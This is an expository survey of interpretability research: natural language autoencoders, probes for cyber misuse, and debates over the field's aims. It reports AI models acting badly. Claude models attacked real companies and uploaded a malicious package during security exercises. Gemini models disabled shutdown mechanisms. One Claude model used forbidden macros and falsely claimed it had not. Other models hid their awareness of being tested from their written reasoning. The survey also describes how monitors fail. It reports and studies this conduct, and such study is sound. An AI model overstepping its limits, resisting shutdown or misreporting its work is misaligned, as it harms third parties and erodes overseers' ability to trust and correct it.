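To suppress a feature, researchers must first find it and guess what it means. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead describes an activation in a few paragraphs of text, whereas the Jacobian lens gives only single words. It consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$. The *reconstructor* $R$ reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

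$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \text{ written by } V \text{ from } h.$$

This works like an SAE, but with written text in place of a list of active dictionary entries. If activations have an average squared distance of 1 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones have an average squared error of 0.3, the explanations account for 70% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 60 to 80% on three Claude models.

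The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers begin by training it on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads the original text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at that point. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for explanations that help the reconstructor.

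Researchers have used NLAs to form hypotheses that they could then confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if Claude had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

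In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91, already active on the original problem, influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA alone cannot show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model follows.

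### Whether the explanations are invented

The verbaliser is a language model, so it can write plausible things that the activation does not contain. Its explanations often include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

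These checks work because the researchers can compare a claim about the text with the text itself, which they cannot do for a claim such as "the model suspects a test". One alternative is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one experiment, Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and its NLA explanation mentioned rabbits, carrots and habits. The researchers changed these to mice, cheese and houses, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the results. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the explanation captured something that affected the rhyme, but it does not confirm the rest of the explanation.

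The model with the hidden objective is a test case with a known answer. Agents with an NLA could identify the objective without access to the training data, but agents with the generic SAE could not do so reliably. For example, when Claude added chocolate to a recipe, the NLA's explanations sometimes attributed this to known biases of reward models.

But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it had already learned about the invented Oxford study. It could have recognised the chocolate from the activation and supplied the rest from its own memory. This makes little difference to an auditor who only wants to discover the objective, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the model was using that information when it wrote the recipe.

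### What internal evidence added after the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In their written reasoning, some of the models called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

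In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Most of the evidence against Anthropic's first explanation came from experiments on behaviour. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Claude had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. The researchers also edited the record just before the point where Claude committed to the upload, then let Claude continue from there. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Claude said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but Claude still took actions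 outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

The evidence from activations was weaker. Claude called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), NLA explanations described the environment as real. The researchers also used the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences where Claude called the environment simulated, words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

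Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. The 19% would be more informative alongside a figure for exercises that really were simulated, since an NLA might describe those as real too. Some explanations only described a real payment page, which doesn't show that Claude held a belief that guided its decisions. Others described Claude as rationalising when it answered questions about its actions. But Claude was writing arguments for continuing at the time, so the NLA may only have been describing their content.

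In another incident, changing the evidence was enough to identify what Claude's decision depended on. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. When the researchers reran the decision, Claude interacted with the company's systems in 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the business was long established left the rate at 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Claude had already identified the company as real, and its decision depended on whether it appeared to have permission.

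### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a team at Google DeepMind explained a worrying behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro in much the same way. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had built a scenario in which models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on a task, which looked like self-preservation. The Google DeepMind team read Gemini's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped interfering.

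The team specialised in interpretability but did not need to examine activations. The model's reasoning suggested a cause, and the team tested it by changing the prompt. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, also found that resistance depended on how clear and strong the instruction to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, models obeyed this instruction less consistently when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

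In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one reader objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour to worry about. A model can resist shutdown without fearing it if it can work out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. This is a fair objection to treating the behaviour as harmless, but it does not contradict the team's explanation.

The experiment also leaves open whether Gemini has a weaker general tendency to resist shutdown that clear instructions override. A scenario in which shutdown interrupts no task could test this. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a later study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism. The researchers said their prompts had not stressed completing any task, so the explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro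 may not apply to this result.

### When written reasoning leaves out the cause

DeepMind's method works only if a model writes down what drives its behaviour, and several models from 2026 have failed to do so. In a training exercise, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added a line to its work saying it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, while the model's written reasoning did not mention a grader.

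Models can also recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. The same researchers ran Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of tests and used an NLA to check 50 tokens from each response. In ten of the sets, the NLA's explanations mentioned a test in more than 5% of responses. In seven of those ten, the written reasoning never mentioned one. For comparison, the NLA flagged 4% of real programming conversations, which amounted to two conversations, both about designing tests. The NLA's rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if it tracks suspicion of a test, though nobody can directly observe what a model believes.

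Written reasoning can even make a monitor less accurate. After the incidents, Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, on the record of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Claude's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

Training may make the problem worse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's reasoning can become less informative when developers optimise the model against a monitor that reads that reasoning. The cases from 2026 give good reason to check a model's reasoning against other evidence, but they do not establish that reasoning is becoming steadily less reliable. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 is considerably more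 likely than earlier models to mention that it may be in a test. The biased reasoning of Mythos 5 was also less common in later models.

### Probes for cyber misuse

An NLA generates about 500 tokens to explain one activation, which takes far too much compute to check every conversation. A linear probe needs very little extra computation, because its inputs are activations the model has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used the paper's findings in public versions of Gemini.

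The probes read the residual stream at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe scores every token, combines the scores into one number for the whole input, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 4, and the threshold is 0. On its own, the request averages 4 and sets off the alarm. In an input with 980 other tokens that each score −1, the average is $(80-980)/1000 = -0.9$, so there is no alarm.

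Taking the highest-scoring token instead would fix this but cause false alarms, since a very long input is likely to contain a stray token with a high score. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. If token $j$ has score $s_j$ and the probe gives it weight $a_j$, then for one set of weights

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

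With equal weights, the harmful request still scores 4, but a single stray token scoring 5 among nine tokens at −1 gives only $(5-9)/10=-0.4$.

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs and then tested them on long ones, including harmless inputs that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
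| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weights) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes detected short attacks reasonably well but were nearly useless on long ones. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash and had an overall error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms on ordinary requests count most toward this overall rate. The probe missed 42% of the attacks that an automated system had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

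When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If 100 of a million requests were attacks, it would correctly flag about 91 of them along with about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be genuine. One remedy is to use the probe's result in clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

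### Detecting harm in the model's response

The Gemini probes are applied only to the user's input. A request for malware gets the same score whether Gemini refuses or writes the malware, so the score cannot explain why Gemini did one or the other. A developer who wants to interrupt harmful responses but allow refusals and safe advice also has to monitor what the model writes.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built such a monitor for the company's model, Beam. Their probe updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so its score can rise during a harmful request, fall during a refusal and rise again if the model starts to help. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from long conversations in which the model used tools. Because each passage had its own label, the probe could learn to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply to it. Probes trained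 with one label per conversation were better at detecting that a conversation contained harm, but worse at locating it.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. With its threshold set the same way, Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7% of the harmful passages. On isolated requests, however, language models did better than the probe when both had to keep false alarms low. The probe detected harmful requests more reliably than harmful help from the model.

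Running the probe on an additional processor reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the response are counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour they tested, at least one successful attack went undetected.

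A probe can correctly flag harmful help without showing why the model gave it. Beam might have failed to recognise that the request was harmful, or it might have recognised this but given more weight to the instruction to be helpful. The probe could give the same score in both cases, as with the missed emergencies in triage.

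## Proposals for what interpretability research should aim at

Researchers disagree about what interpretability is for, and whether a monitor that cannot explain what it flags counts as a success depends on the answer. One group wants a systematic search for algorithms. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards work that could make AI safer soon. Another group would judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible.

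### A library of basic operations

In *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have collected many isolated mechanisms but cannot explain how models combine them to solve problems. Their programme, AlgEval, describes a model's algorithms in terms of a vocabulary of *primitives*, basic operations that the model can use in many tasks, and a grammar of ways to combine them. Two candidate primitives are detecting a repeated name and reducing attention to it, both performed by attention heads in GPT-2.

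The programme has five parts:

1. Build a library of primitives, using both the theory of algorithms and observations of models.
2. Collect simple tasks that require particular primitives, such as copying a sequence of tokens.
3. Record the mechanisms that implement each primitive, since there may be several, and the tools for finding them.
4. Study how primitives combine, and whether the same combinations recur in other tasks and models.
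5. Use ablation to check what each primitive contributes.

Eberle and colleagues want researchers to start with candidate algorithms, because they doubt that anyone can interpret data without expectations. This approach requires tasks with known solution methods, such as modular addition, which can be done with trigonometric identities.

### Looking for a search algorithm in Llama

Eberle and colleagues used finding a route through a building as their case study. They gave the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 a description of how the rooms connect and a yes-or-no question about a path from the lobby to a goal room. The rooms formed a tree, so only one route led to each room.

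There are two standard ways to search a tree. Suppose the lobby leads to rooms A and B, A leads to C and D, and B leads to E and F. *Breadth-first search* visits all the nearer rooms before any farther ones, in the order A, B, C, D, E, F. *Depth-first search* follows one branch to its end before trying the next, in the order A, C, D, B, E, F.

The researchers assumed that each layer might carry out one step. In every layer, they found the two rooms with the most similar activations and took the connection between them as that layer's step in the search. They compared the resulting sequence with every order in which either algorithm could explore the tree, and counted steps in the right order even if other layers came between them. The larger model matched neither algorithm well, with an average of 18% of the steps matching for breadth-first search and 24% for depth-first search.

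The attention patterns were more informative. In 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one. The reverse was true in only three. Attention to the goal room peaked in layers 13 and 14, and around layer 19 the final token's attention shifted to the correct answer. The researchers suggest that the model gradually directs its attention along the path to the goal instead of searching the whole building.

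The low matches are evidence against textbook search only if each layer corresponds to a step of the search and similar activations mean that the model is examining a connection. Neither assumption is certain. A layer can process many connections at once, and from layer 4 onwards the relationships between the rooms' activations changed smoothly, with no distinct steps.

The results also don't rule out a compact algorithm of another kind. In the example, only one door leads into D, so someone who starts at D can go back to A and then to the lobby without searching. The model may do something similar, since the researchers describe attention spreading from each room to the ones before it. The case study relied on observing attention and activations, so to test this the researchers would have to intervene on the model, for example by inserting activations from a building where D lies behind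 B.

### Whether there is a compact algorithm to find

One objection to the programme is that large models may have no short algorithm for most of what they do. Nikankin and colleagues found a large collection of narrow rules even for adding two numbers. Eberle and colleagues also list low complexity among the qualities of a good algorithm, but someone who starts with textbook methods and prefers simple ones could describe a simpler procedure than the model follows. The short algorithm described for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku was simpler than the model's actual procedure.

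The programme's candidate hypotheses include untidy ones, such as heuristics and *amortised inference*, in which a model stores frequently used lines of reasoning in its weights instead of working everything out afresh. Finding that a model relies on memorised answers would be useful, because it would suggest where the model will fail.

The primitives could also be few and simple even if the complete procedure is long. Haiku used the same feature to add 6 and 9 in a journal citation and in ordinary sums, which is the kind of reuse the programme needs. But nobody has shown how much of a language model's behaviour a library of such operations would cover, and the case for AlgEval largely depends on that.

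If existing models have no compact algorithms, developers might train new models that do. Eberle and colleagues suggest training with penalties that favour simple, reusable operations. They also suggest studying the algorithms that models carry out in their written reasoning, though they warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

In 2025, some researchers thought that designing rigorous tests of algorithms probably required better reasoning than AI models had. That view has quickly become outdated, because AI agents at Goodfire have since run experiments on individual neurons and written descriptions of them. Thousands of small rules are less of an obstacle if people do not have to find and test each one themselves.

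### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's team gave up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering because it still seemed far out of reach. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that interpretability had already helped with safety, but that its successes came from very incomplete knowledge of models. One of their main examples is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the ambition to understand models almost completely had been useless in that work, which succeeded by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

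The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was another reason. For much of 2024, the researchers tried to reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. They succeeded, but could not say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what it would be useful for. They learned much more from practical tests, such as detecting harmful intent.

They now recommend measuring progress with *proxy tasks*, which researchers can test on current models as stand-ins for goals concerning future ones. For example, if the goal is to discover whether a future model is secretly pursuing its own aims, a suitable proxy task is to find an objective that other researchers have hidden in a current model. The team judges a proxy task by whether success would convince them that they were closer to the real goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error did not meet this standard.

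A proxy task can also be misleading. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a set of such examples and miss every lie the model planned without writing down its plan. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal.

On any task, researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning or training a probe. The team followed this rule when it explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown without examining activations. More complicated methods are welcome if the simple ones fail and the complicated ones demonstrably work.

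These proposals still allow research into algorithms. A proxy task can be to test a prediction based on a proposed mechanism, as Wang and colleagues did when they predicted that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 to make mistakes. But the team also wants researchers to study models and situations that resemble future systems. It considers toy models and GPT-2 small too artificial unless there is an especially convincing case for using them. The two best-known recovered algorithms, for modular addition and for choosing between two names, both come from such settings, and Nanda was the first author of the addition study.

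### Curiosity and the two-week check

Nanda, Engels and colleagues still see a role for curiosity, but they advise researchers to limit open-ended exploration to a fixed period and then show that what they found helps with some task. Researchers who have found no suitable task by the end of the period may extend it once. Their own team aims to know after two weeks whether a direction is promising.

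Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to this way of choosing research in the discussion of the team's post. Ngo argued that open-ended curiosity often drives important scientific contributions, and that people can rarely foresee how a breakthrough will be used. Ngo's example was Newton, who could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it, and would have been at an even greater disadvantage if limited to plans expected to work within ten years. Ngo feared that a generation of safety researchers was settling for small improvements and no longer trying to understand intelligence well enough to solve the underlying problem. Ngo considered pragmatic interpretability a step in that direction, though a more principled one than other work in the field.

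Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI without solving the whole problem. Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven the development of AI, and so had helped create the dangers that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that the field had originally tried to understand cognition, but that deep learning had led researchers to put this aim on hold in favour of results that were easier to measure.

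The team had anticipated much of this objection. It accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work and that its time limits may prevent some of them. Its members disagree about how much undirected work the field should do, but they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably choose something more practical. They also say that researchers must decide after two weeks whether to continue, but don't have to stop.

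This dispute is hard to settle from interpretability's past record. Suppose that one curiosity-driven project in a hundred produces something worth 500, the rest produce nothing, and every practical project is worth 3. Curiosity-driven projects are then worth more on average, at 5 compared with 3. But there is still a 60% chance ($0.99^{50}$) that 50 of them would all fail. A run of failures is therefore weak evidence against Ngo's view. People could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any number of failures, which is why the team wants regular checks.

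The history of modular addition gives some support to both sides. Researchers took from 2023 to 2024 to explain the MLP's part, much longer than two weeks, but the resulting proof applies to a network used only for this research.

### What Anthropic keeps of its older programme

Anthropic's team had long tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how those components interact, a goal that DeepMind's team gave up. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the Anthropic team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year.

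A model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what it does, so developers may need to look for problems in its activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has more misbehaviour to investigate, including attacks on real companies during security exercises, and it wants to predict how training will shape a model, because attempts to improve Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

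The team is continuing its basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but much of this research describes models at a higher level than individual features and connections. In July 2026, for example, Gurnee and colleagues presented evidence that language models have a small, privileged set of representations that they can report on and use flexibly in reasoning. Much more processing happens automatically, outside this set. Such a finding is more informative about how a model works than a list of features, but it does not identify the steps that lead to a particular answer.

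The older methods are still useful as checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used an attribution graph to check what their written explanations had suggested about Claude and the rigged calculation tool. They used a partial account of the mechanism to test a claim about one response, whereas researchers in the older programme would have treated such an account as a small piece of a complete description.

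Anthropic may be turning away from full decomposition just as it becomes more feasible. Cammarata argues that most neurons are already readable, so the prospects for understanding whole networks are far better than researchers had feared. But Lindsey's reasons for the shift mostly concern urgency, and would still apply if Cammarata were right. An explanation of a whole model in five years would not help Anthropic decide whether to release its next model.

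Verifying the output of its tools is a harder problem for the new approach. When a model writes less about its reasoning, developers have to rely more on probes or written explanations of its activations, and they have less to check them against. Anthropic already found the activation evidence from the cybersecurity incidents inconclusive on its own. Knowing more about the mechanism would make such evidence easier to judge, so work on monitoring may create a need for some of the slower research.

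### Judging research by the decisions it enables

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability research *actionable* if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. For example, a developer might remove some training data, or a doctor might overrule a model's diagnosis.

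One proposal is to rate research on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers say what someone should do. "This could inform work on fairness" scores low, while instructions for which activations to change, and by how much, score high. *Validation* is how good the evidence is that the action helps. Karvonen and Marks's work on hiring would score well on both, because they specified an edit and showed that it reduced bias in realistic conditions. Basu and colleagues were just as specific about how to change a model's response to medical emergencies, but most of their interventions brought no overall benefit.

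To be validated, a method should also do better than ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not just other interpretability methods. It should work across models and settings and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. For instance, if a neuron controls the tone of a film review, changing its activation should not change the facts in the review. An explanation meant for users should help them with their task, and researchers can find out whether it does only by testing it on people.

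Orgad and colleagues blame the field's incentives for how rarely researchers meet this standard. Journals and conferences accept papers that introduce new methods without requiring a use for those methods, and reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the paper was not actionable enough.

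David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is essential. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, without requiring every project to be useful immediately. This only partly answers Bau, because a standard that reviewers apply to most papers will influence what people choose to study, even if it officially allows exceptions.

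### Whether the standard favours features

The two scales are not defined in terms of features or algorithms, but in practice features have an advantage. Once researchers find a direction in the activations, the obvious next step is to monitor it, add it or remove it. Orgad and colleagues' highly rated examples include removing knowledge with the help of SAEs and examining activations during a safety audit of Claude. They rate Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 low on both scales, although they value it as a foundation for later research. The study recovered most of the algorithm GPT-2 uses to choose between two names, but that counts for little on these scales if nobody needs to change the behavior.

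Some of their tests, however, favor recovering algorithms over identifying features. These tests check whether an intervention has precisely the predicted effect, and their example is an algorithm. Someone who understands how a model sorts a list should be able to find the part that compares two items and make the model swap them in its output. Finding a feature for "sorted list" would not enable anyone to do that. Knowing the steps should also help meet the requirement that a finding work in new settings, because an algorithm can be used to predict what happens on untried inputs.

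An algorithmic finding can also become actionable long after its discovery. Orgad and colleagues credit induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The heads provided a mechanism for learning from examples in the prompt, which earlier models of Mamba's type had lacked. Nobody could have validated that use when the heads were discovered, so ratings made soon after publication will tend to undervalue algorithmic findings unless reviewers later revise the ratings.

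### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Some of the disagreement between these proposals is empirical, such as how much of a model's behaviour a compact algorithm can reproduce. Researchers could test this by writing out the rules they have found for a task, using only those rules to predict the model's answers to new inputs, and measuring how accuracy increases as they add rules. If a few dozen rules were enough, Eberle and colleagues' programme would look promising. If accuracy were still rising slowly after thousands, researchers would have less to gain from looking for a short description. The result could well differ between addition and hiring.

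Another factual question is whether researchers can find such algorithms soon enough to be useful. Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue for practical work partly because they think very powerful AI could arrive fairly soon. Automation could make finding the algorithms in time either more or less likely, since AI systems that speed up interpretability research also speed up the development of models that need interpreting.

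People who agree on these facts could still want different things from an explanation. Suppose an employer's model rejects too many applicants with gaps in employment. A scientist who wants *understanding* would like to know how the model combines a gap with everything else on the CV, whether or not anyone can use the answer. Someone who wants *correction* only needs to know that removing a direction stops the unfair rejections and leaves other decisions alone. A regulator who wants *assurance* needs grounds for believing that the model will not reject people for the same reason in situations nobody has tested.

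Assurance is the most demanding of the three. Orgad and colleagues doubt that behavioural testing alone could reveal every hidden backdoor, and describe verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. DeepMind's proxy tasks can show that a method detects a particular kind of problem, but can't rule out other kinds. A regulator might therefore support the search for algorithms while thinking it unlikely to succeed. An employer who needs to correct one bias could reasonably choose a method that takes less work, even if the algorithm could be recovered.
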